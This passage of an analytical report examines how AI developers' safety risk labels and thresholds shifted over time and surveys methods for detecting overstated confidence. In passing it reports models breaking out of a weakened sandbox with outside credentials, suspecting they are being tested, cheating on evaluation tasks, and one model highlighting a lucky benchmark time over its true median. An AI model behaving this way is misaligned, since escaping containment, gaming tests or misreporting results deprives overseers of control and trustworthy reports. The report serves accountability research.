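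Anthropic also accepted in the August report that the evidence might still support "very low". If both labels were defensible and the company chose the more worrying one, part of the change reflects a more cautious choice of label rather than a difference between the models.

The danger that the label describes also changed somewhat. In its February risk report, Anthropic called this danger "sabotage", and one of the report's main claims was that the model had no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. In August, Anthropic called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It now argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low and that its safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe from it. This argument relies more on safeguards, so it can also fail if they don't work. That makes "low" a reasonable label even for a model that behaves much as its predecessor did.

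A safeguard against a different danger, biological weapons, had already failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with such weapons did not run on the platforms that contractors used to rate the models' answers. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the February risk report did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as suspicious, but found no clear malicious use.

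ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of the gap. The February rating had been too reassuring from the day Anthropic published it. Correcting it was justified, although nothing about the models or the threshold had changed.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it assess how candid the August report was. According to iXBT, the model rated the report mostly candid but criticized it for making one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and for leaving out the most informative incident. A model's opinion of its developer's report on that same model is weak evidence, but the criticism is harder to dismiss because Anthropic accepted it as fair.

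Since August, the "low" risk label has covered models that behave very differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most tasks were impossible to complete without escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

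Keeping the label at "low" rather than returning it to "very low" was defensible despite a twelvefold improvement, because some of that improvement may exist only in tests. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the Mythos 5.2 generation's outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said that this made real-world behaviour harder to predict. However, the label does not show readers either the improvement or the more frequent suspicion.

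### The thresholds that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic changed two threshold definitions in the period covered by the August report, including the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. iXBT reports that this threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic's reason, given in the Mythos 5.1 card, is that rare expert talent is "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons".

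That is sensible to measure, because help with a step that attackers could manage anyway adds little danger. But the new definition is narrower. A model could make a team of experts far more productive without replacing any of them, and so help significantly while staying below the threshold.

Results for Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi, show how much the definition can matter. Expert teams used the model for 16 hours on a research problem involving either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These figures suggest that the model would meet a definition based on whether it helps significantly.

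However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. These failures count heavily against the model if the question is whether it can replace a rare expert. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold, but the same results would have made that judgment much harder to defend under the older wording.

The other rewritten threshold concerns AI research. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it asked whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the current threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is clearly more demanding than replacing an entry-level researcher. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI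 progress, so that one year brings what two years would have brought before.

The doubling route fills a gap that METR had identified in February's argument, since a model could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Several conditions apply:

- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that hiring more people or buying more computers is not enough.
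- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.
- The company may "observe or expect" the doubling, so it does not have to wait until the faster progress shows up in test scores.

Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling productivity. If AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast.

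The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic compares its current pace both with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index, then by 15 for reasons unrelated to AI, and now improve by 20. The current pace is double the original but only a third faster than the best pace without AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from factors other than AI. If so, that year's progress could raise the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

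### What METR found in August's report

METR reviewed two parts of the August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. That conclusion supports the August label, but the reviewers judged Anthropic's case on the facts Anthropic had chosen to include.

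For the section on automated research, METR had much more information, including non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from models in existence on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold for doubled progress, which it calls an early-warning threshold. The two findings are consistent, because an early warning should come before the risk becomes high.

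In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, and few readers would have guessed how close to double the company's own figures were.

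METR also assessed the pace of progress after the July cut-off. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 and its best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

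Both ranges include 2, so they don't show whether progress had doubled. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing after the November assessment, thought that it had been crossed. She and the other researchers may not disagree much, since her judgement covered several more months of progress.

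The label for automated research changed between the two risk reports, and readers could easily miss it. METR described the February conclusion as "very low", but in the later Mythos 5.1 card Anthropic wrote that it "continue[d]" to assess the risk as low. In August, ai.rud.is wrote that this rating "stays at 'low'", though with less conviction, because Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy. Weaker tests and faster research are good reasons for a worse label, but a reader who thinks the label never changed won't look for them.

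### A threshold met in advance

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner found that a day later, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. Its reasons were the abilities it expected later models to have and how fast its work was advancing overall, not anything its current models had already done.

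thezvi, reviewing the system card, accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers, since METR had just estimated that research at the company was going about 1.9 times as fast. The accusation seems too strong. One document is about a single released model and the other about the company's research as a whole, including more capable internal models, and Anthropic had admitted uncertainty about the first. But someone who read only the system card would have learned that the threshold was unmet, one day before the company announced the opposite in a document that few people outside finance would read.

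Anthropic's use of forecasts makes sense. In the filing, it acknowledged that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators" and that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If it waited until benchmark scores proved that progress had doubled, the models responsible would already exist. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists such forecasts among the material it could not share.

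Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report on how the company stood under its own policy. His reason is plausible, but until Anthropic publishes more, outsiders cannot tell how much of the change in November came from new evidence and how much from greater willingness to act on a forecast.

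### OpenAI and the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, a model's risk label depends on where the company places the burden of proof. The company can assume the model is below a threshold until tests show otherwise, or assume it is above the threshold until tests rule that out. OpenAI moved from the first approach to the second for biology in 2025.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3, a reasoning model, that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI did not rate o3 High because the models had not clearly reached that point. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as High, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give novices this kind of help.

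OpenAI used the same version of its safety policy for both models, so the definition of High had not changed. The agent's extra tools may have made it more capable, but OpenAI said the evidence still fell short of proof. If OpenAI had applied its April approach in July, it could have described the agent as on the cusp too.

A simple calculation shows why a company might reasonably make this switch. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, H the cost of wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe, and C the cost of wrongly restricting a safe one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which gives:

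p > C / (C + H)

If restricting a safe model is as bad as treating a dangerous one as safe, the company should restrict a model when the chance that it has crossed the High threshold is above 50%. If treating a dangerous model as safe is 19 times as bad, the company should restrict the model when that chance is above 5%. A model with a 20% chance of having crossed would be labeled High under the second policy but not the first. The cautious label is often the right choice for deciding on safeguards, and it misleads readers only if they take it to mean that the model has probably crossed the threshold.

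OpenAI's 2026 statements about Astra are easier to follow because it used different words for doubt and for demonstrated ability. In August it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and in September it rated the model Critical after Astra successfully attacked a hardened operating system in testing. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution, but it would use the same word for a proven capability.

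Anthropic's burden of proof has also shifted, though less visibly. Version 3 of its safety policy, adopted in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports in which the company argues for a level of risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes the policy's basic principle as flexibility and a "strong argument", and calls the policy a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. According to thezvi's summary, Dario Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility lets a company fix a badly designed threshold, as Anthropic arguably did when it added the doubling of progress. It also requires readers to check which definition was in force for each report before comparing the reports' labels.

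### Sorting the changes

The table sorts each step by its main cause, though several have more than one. "Unexplained" means that the public evidence does not account for the change, even if the company had good private reasons for it.

| Step | What changed | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.6: "very low" kept | A more capable model; METR agreed with the label, but partly on evidence from after the release | Justified update |
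| Mythos Preview: "very low, but higher" | Anthropic judged the risk higher and kept the label | Justified update, visible only in the full phrase |
| Opus 5 to the August report: "very low" to "low" | Disclosed break-ins, greater uncertainty and a partly new argument | Justified update |
| August to Mythos 5.2: "low" kept | Better behaviour in tests, but more suspicion of being tested | Justified update: the evidence pointed both ways |
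| Known chemical and biological weapons: rating worsened | Anthropic discovered that filters had been off for eleven months | Justified update |
| Novel weapons: "significantly help" to "functionally replace" | The wording of the threshold | Redefinition |
| AI research: automating a junior's work to doubling progress | What the threshold measures | Redefinition |
| AI research: "very low" to "low" | Tests became too easy and research sped up | Justified update |
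| AI research threshold: unmet in August, met in November | Anthropic relied on forecasts that it has not published | Unexplained change |
| o3 to ChatGPT agent: "on the cusp" to High | The burden of proof, and possibly the agent's abilities | Redefinition of the proof required |
| Astra: "cannot rule out" Critical | New test results and expert opinion | Justified update |
| Astra: Critical | A demonstrated attack on a hardened system | Justified update |

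## How can drift be detected and measured?

The simplest way to look for drift is to check whether the evidence published with a report supports one of its conclusions. More demanding methods include scoring many reports against a checklist, asking readers what they believe, and waiting to see whether a judgement comes true. The table lists seven methods, roughly in order of effort.

| Method | What it can find | Use on AI safety reports |
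|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim audit | Conclusions with no stated link to the evidence | Used |
| Scoring against a standard | Missing information | Used |
| Graded review | Claims that are more confident than their support | Used |
| Comparing versions | Changed wording, definitions and caveats | Used |
| Certainty-scoring software | Sentences that sound surer than their sources | Proposed, from research on science communication |
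| Reader experiment | How much confidence arises in the writing and how much in the reading | Proposed, though climate reports and official statistics have had similar tests |
| Scoring past judgements | Whether stated chances match later events | Used informally on a few claims |

Only the reader experiment puts numbers on warranted, stated and received confidence together.

### Auditing one claim at a time

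In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed recent claims by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about their models' dangerous capabilities. For each claim, he checked which results the company cited and whether it explained why those results indicated safety. His article, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argues that the companies usually gave no such explanation.

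OpenAI published four biology tests of o3. It described one as close to saturation, meaning models had nearly reached the top score. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed the model just short of its High threshold, without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them. It gave no figure for what would be sufficient.

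Anthropic's cybersecurity claim was even harder to check. Its earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had passed two of three tests on simulated computer networks. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported only "generally higher performance" on all three and concluded that the model did not have dangerous capabilities.

Stein-Perlman also looked for signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, but METR had already obtained 0.51 with the older model. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's results. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated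 the score to allow the model several attempts.

An audit like this needs only public documents and someone who understands the tests. Its main weakness is that the auditor chooses the examples. Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. An audit also can't show that an unexplained conclusion is wrong. For example, Google DeepMind did not state its thresholds for cybersecurity, but Stein-Perlman accepted that its model's scores were low enough to suggest the model was safe.

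A company should be able to describe some results that would have worried it, even if it relies on expert judgement. It could fairly defend using judgement by saying that its experts weigh many kinds of evidence and that no honest rule would turn test scores into a verdict.

### Scoring reports against a checklist

A fixed checklist stops the auditor from choosing which faults to look for. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

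| Group | Example of what a company should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which results would rule the capability in or out |
| Construction and grading | How many questions the test has, and how graders marked the answers |
| Elicitation | Which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the best from the model |
| Performance | How uncertain the score is, and how many times testers ran the test |
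| Baseline | How well human experts did, and who they were |
| Interpretation | How long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

The last group is most directly relevant to drift. A reader who knows that staff had two days to interpret the results, or disagreed about them, has good reason to give the conclusion less weight.

A scorer marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit requires a minimum set of details, and full credit requires all or most of a longer list. A company can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if an independent organisation vouches for them.

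In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so the industry's reporting as a whole is probably worse than the results suggest. Usually, two of the three researchers scored each test independently, and all three then met to resolve disagreements. They also sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections.

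Every report left large gaps. OpenAI's o3 report at least partially met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report at most 5 of 19.

However, the companies omitted different things. Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria in total, some of which are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. At least one report partially or fully met 16 of them, so a company that adopted its rivals' best practices would fill many of its own gaps. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have overturned the report's conclusions. Stein-Perlman had made this last criticism of the same three companies, and the more systematic study supports him.

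Missing information can greatly change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed a moderate improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This second comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Still, a reader who saw it would be much less easily reassured than one who saw only Google DeepMind's chart.

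In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test that asked for the single correct answer, so o3 appeared to be no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after OpenAI's report, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might hide an improvement.

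STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are or whether the conclusion follows from them. A company could meet every criterion and still describe a 5% risk as negligible. The scores also depend on judgement. The three researchers, who had all helped to write the standard, acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently.

Other omissions concern the evaluators rather than the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86.

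| Item | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choices made | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

"Integrity" covers how an organisation chose and paid its evaluators, including any conflicts of interest. Only three reports disclosed anything about this, and they mostly described the people who supplied human comparison scores, not the evaluators. Reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero, so independent evaluators did no better than companies on this item. Only seven reports described the evaluators' access, computing resources or time. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model failed a test because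 it lacked the ability or because the testers lacked time and good tools.

None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would no longer apply, for instance after the model was trained further. Readers can therefore keep relying on a result long after it stops being accurate for the product they use.

A scale from 0 to 2 leaves out a lot of detail. Staufer and colleagues count OpenAI's report on o1 among those that discuss limitations, but note that it considers only what OpenAI tested, not weaknesses in how OpenAI tested it. An average also gives a missing budget the same weight as a missing assumption, although the assumption may matter far more to the conclusion. Such scores are better for finding gaps in a report than for ranking companies.

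### Grading the argument and the conclusion separately

METR grades each major claim in a risk report on whether the information is clear and adequate, whether the reasoning is rigorous and its strength honestly stated, and whether METR agrees with the claim given everything it knows. METR (2025) already assessed information and rigour separately in its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

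Separate grades can show exactly where an argument is weak. METR graded three linked claims in Anthropic's February 2026 case about automated research as follows:

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research and is not very close to doing so | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
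| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted the first and last claims but was unsure whether the first was enough to show that the risk was low. A single overall grade would have hidden this, because "agree" would have suggested that the argument was sound, and "significant issues" might have suggested that the conclusion was false.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades 15 claims. METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It found the information sufficient for every claim where it graded the information, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven claims, including the headline verdict that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

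METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial test scenarios. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR also complained that Anthropic never indicated how much bad behaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals, so readers again could not tell what would have changed the company's mind.

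METR sorts individual problems into three levels of severity:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

The grades for rigour are a better guide to drift than the severity levels, which depend on whether METR still accepts the conclusion. METR may accept it for reasons that the company never gave. In its updated review of the case about automated research, METR found no critical issues, but only because it could draw on outside evidence. Without that evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would probably have graded some issues critical if the answers had been inadequate. A published argument can therefore be far too weak for its conclusion and still have no critical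 issues.

Outsiders also can't fully reproduce the grades, because some rest on private information. METR first saw a significant issue in how Anthropic had checked whether its training tasks rewarded the pursuit of power. After Anthropic shared more results, METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR had learned by then that the automatic check had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but this didn't prevent the downgrade because people at Anthropic had given those tasks a basic review.

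In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that a test of whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

### Comparing one version with the next

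Comparing successive reports on the same test can reveal a dropped caveat that readers of the newer report alone would miss. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described its version of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out a dangerous capability. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* notes that Anthropic did not mention this in its Claude 4 report and placed the models below the threshold.

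Comparing drafts of a single report can be even more useful, because the model stays the same. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, one from 11 February 2026 and a revised one from 3 March. The revisions allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had mainly addressed dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR thought such goals could also arise at other stages of training.

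The overall verdict was "very low but not negligible" in both versions, but the revised version argued for it better, which narrowed the gap between the strength of the argument and the stated confidence. Because the verdicts were identical, a reader would have had to compare the arguments in both versions to see how much weaker the original was.

Old versions of reports and reviews are worth preserving. If a company quietly replaces a flawed report, and its reviewer replaces the review too, nobody can later measure how far the original overstated its evidence. METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's case about automated research, one of the report as it stood and one anticipating corrections. METR recommends the first to readers because it covers the report that Anthropic gave it.

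A comparison should cover definitions and evidence as well as labels. Anthropic makes this easier by listing its rewritten thresholds near the start of the August 2026 report. Readers who look only at labels can miss more serious problems. Two of the four risk ratings that ai.rud.is compared had worsened by August, but according to The Next Web, most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. The Next Web considered the failure of the biological weapons filters most serious, and Anthropic disclosed that much later in the report.

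Comparing versions works only when something changes. A company that overstates its case by the same amount in every report will look perfectly consistent.

### Software that rates certainty

Software could do part of the slow work of reading hundreds of pages side by side. Science communication researchers have trained language models to rate how certain a sentence sounds, using people's ratings of sentences from research papers and news stories. Such a model can compare how certain a finding sounds in a paper with how certain it sounds in a headline.

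The software could pair each sentence in a system card's summary with the detailed result behind it and flag the pairs in which the summary sounds more certain. A person would then check the flagged pairs. For Opus 4.6, it might have paired the "0 of 16" survey result near the front of the system card with the staff's original answers much further back.

But the main problem with that claim was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Software that rates only the wording would miss this, because a false number can be worded as confidently as a true one, even in the same sentence.

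Software trained to detect firmness would also have trouble with several phrases common in safety reports. "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices" is a firm statement about weak evidence, and "The risk is very low" is a firm statement about a small chance. The software could give both the same score, although they would lead a reader to very different beliefs about danger. When NDTV dropped "in small ways" from the finding about chemical weapons, it exaggerated the amount of help but made the sentence no more certain. A certainty score would miss this change because it doesn't measure the amount of help.

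Errors also grow when the software compares two sentences. Suppose its rating of one sentence is typically wrong by half a point on a six-point scale. If the errors are independent, its estimate of the difference between two sentences will typically be wrong by about 0.7 points (0.5 × √2). A shift from "suggests" to "shows" might be no larger than that. The software could still detect an average shift across hundreds of pairs, but its estimate for any one pair would be unreliable.

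System cards also differ from the texts the software was trained on. Before using it on system cards, researchers would need to have people rate a few hundred sentences from real ones and check that its scores match their ratings. Even then, the scores would describe only the wording, and a very certain sentence is not drift if the evidence is overwhelming.

### A measurement with readers

The most direct way to measure drift is to ask people for numbers at each stage. Take the invented Model A, which scored 56% on a laboratory test, and suppose that its developer has run several more tests and published a report. The report concludes that the model "very likely" lacks expert-level laboratory skill. Three groups each state how probable they think it is that the model lacks the skill:

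| Group | What they see | Average answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 outside reviewers | The methods and results, without the conclusions | 70% |
| The report's authors | Everything; they state what "very likely" means | 90% |
| 200 readers | The published summary | 97% |

The reviewers' answer is an estimate of warranted confidence, the authors' answer is the stated confidence, and the readers' answer is the received confidence. The total drift is 27 percentage points, of which 20 come from the writing (warranted to stated) and 7 from the reading (stated to received).

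The writing looks like almost the whole problem in these figures because of the unit they use. The reviewers put the chance that the model has the skill at 30%, the authors at 10% and the readers at 3%. The writing and the reading each cut the estimate by about two-thirds, so the two steps are almost equally large by this measure.

The smaller number can also matter more to a decision. Suppose a mistake would be harmful enough to make restrictions worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The reviewers and the authors would both restrict Model A. A reader who believed the chance was 3% would release it.

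Both gaps would have to be larger than the uncertainty in the averages. If the reviewers' answers had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval around their average would be about 7 points either side, so a 20-point gap would be clear. With 200 readers and a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be about 1.4 points either side, narrow enough to establish the 7-point gap too. With only 20 readers, it would be almost 5 points either side, and the 7-point gap would be much less certain.

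An average can also hide serious disagreement. If the authors meant 90%, and half the readers answered 80% and half 100%, the readers would average 90% and appear to agree with the authors. The experimenter should therefore publish the spread of answers. The authors also need to answer separately before they discuss the question. Otherwise they could agree on a phrase while meaning different things by it, as Kent's colleagues did.

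The 20-point gap could come from exaggeration by the authors or from convincing evidence that they saw but could not publish. Another group of reviewers, with full access to the company's data, would help separate these explanations. If that group answered 85%, then 15 of the 20 points would come from evidence missing from the report and only 5 from overconfidence. Missing evidence calls for more disclosure, while overconfidence calls for different wording.

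The reviewers could also be wrong. If they all trusted a test that a model could easily recognise as a test, 70% would be too high, and the true drift would be larger than 27 points.

Real readers might also move in the opposite direction, towards 50%, as they did in the experiments with climate reports. If Model A's readers answered 80%, their interpretation would undo half of the drift from the writing. The public would end up closer to the evidence, but only because two errors had partly cancelled out. An expert who read the wording exactly as intended would be misled by the full 20 points.

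The same design can test a remedy before publication. The experimenter randomly gives half the readers the original summary and the other half a version with an added number or caveat. The better version brings readers closer to the reviewers' answer, whether or not it makes them more worried.

### Scoring past judgements

Evaluators can also check stated confidence against later outcomes. If a company gives each of 20 claims a 90% probability, about 18 should turn out to be true. If only 14 do, the company was probably overconfident. If the claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, 14 or fewer would turn out to be true only about 1% of the time.

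The Brier score summarizes such a record in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. With 14 of 20 claims true, a company that had said 90% each time would score 0.25, and one that had said 70% would score 0.21. The overconfident company would do no better than one that had said 50% each time, which would also score 0.25.

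This works for claims that come true or fail often enough to count, but the most important claims in risk reports concern catastrophes that almost never happen. Suppose one company thinks each of its models has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 3%. The probability that ten models cause no catastrophe is 99% under the first estimate and 74% under the second. That outcome is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the first estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 30, and both companies would have excellent Brier scores. By the formula for runs of failures, it would take 299 models without a catastrophe to put a 95% upper bound of just under 1% on the risk per model.

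Warnings can also make the record unreliable. If a company rates a model as dangerous and restricts access, and nothing bad happens, the warning may have been wrong or the restrictions may have worked. Scoring that case as a false alarm would penalize the company for taking a sensible precaution.

Scoring is more practical for claims that can be checked within months, such as predictions about which tasks a model can complete or how fast research will speed up. In its review of the sabotage report, METR noted a shortage of such predictions about the longer tasks Opus 4.6 could handle. Without them, no one can use later experience to check whether Anthropic judged the model's abilities correctly.

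Checking forecasts against later results could be informative, but it is hard, as a forecast about automated research shows. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR later estimated that benchmark scores at Anthropic were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The forecast looks too low, but the two numbers measure slightly different things, because METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. METR's broader range for the acceleration also began at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, so a strict scorer could not call the forecast definitely wrong.

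Choosing how to measure the outcome is itself a problem. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, based on informal polls and interviews. That figure describes individual productivity, so it does not contradict the 1.9 figure for the pace of progress, but the same forecast could score well or badly depending on which measure the scorer used.

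Even people with unusual access may be unable to determine what happened. METR investigated for 11 weeks and saw extensive private data, but wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from its findings had several plausible interpretations. METR could not determine whether the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so nobody can yet check whether Anthropic was correct when it judged in August that they had not.

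Claims about safeguards are easier to score, because a safeguard was either running or it wasn't. The gap Anthropic found in its biological weapons filters, for example, was enough to show that its February rating had been too reassuring, with or without evidence of misuse. A reviewer could check dozens of such claims each year without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The score would measure how reliable a company's claims about its own safeguards are, but a company with a perfect score could still be badly wrong about the chance of a catastrophe.

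## What can a report's authors do to keep its confidence in line with the evidence?

A company can prevent some drift in confidence by deciding how it will interpret a test before running it. The developer of the invented Model A planned to treat a score below 60% as strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill, and the model answered 28 of 50 questions correctly, or 56%. But a model with a long-run average of 60% on such questions would score 56% or lower about a third of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing such a model under 5%, the developer would have needed a cutoff of 23 correct answers or fewer. With that cutoff, it would have had to report that the test did not rule out the skill.

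Working out the rule in advance also shows whether the test has enough questions. A model that would average 50% gets 23 or fewer of 50 questions right only about a third of the time, so a 50-question test with that cut-off would usually fail to clear the model. A 200-question test with a cut-off of 108 would clear it almost nine times in ten. If the company discovers that its test is too small only after seeing the score, it will be tempted to relax the cut-off instead of writing more questions.

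The rule should also specify which tools the model gets, how to score cheating, how to count missing answers, and whether the best or the typical result counts. Anthropic found its Mythos Preview model exploiting the choice between best and typical results in ordinary work. After speeding up a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. Its notes gave a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a lucky 7.473 as "NEW BEST". The reruns would not have helped the model if the user had specified in advance that only the median counted.

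### What happened when researchers had to commit in advance

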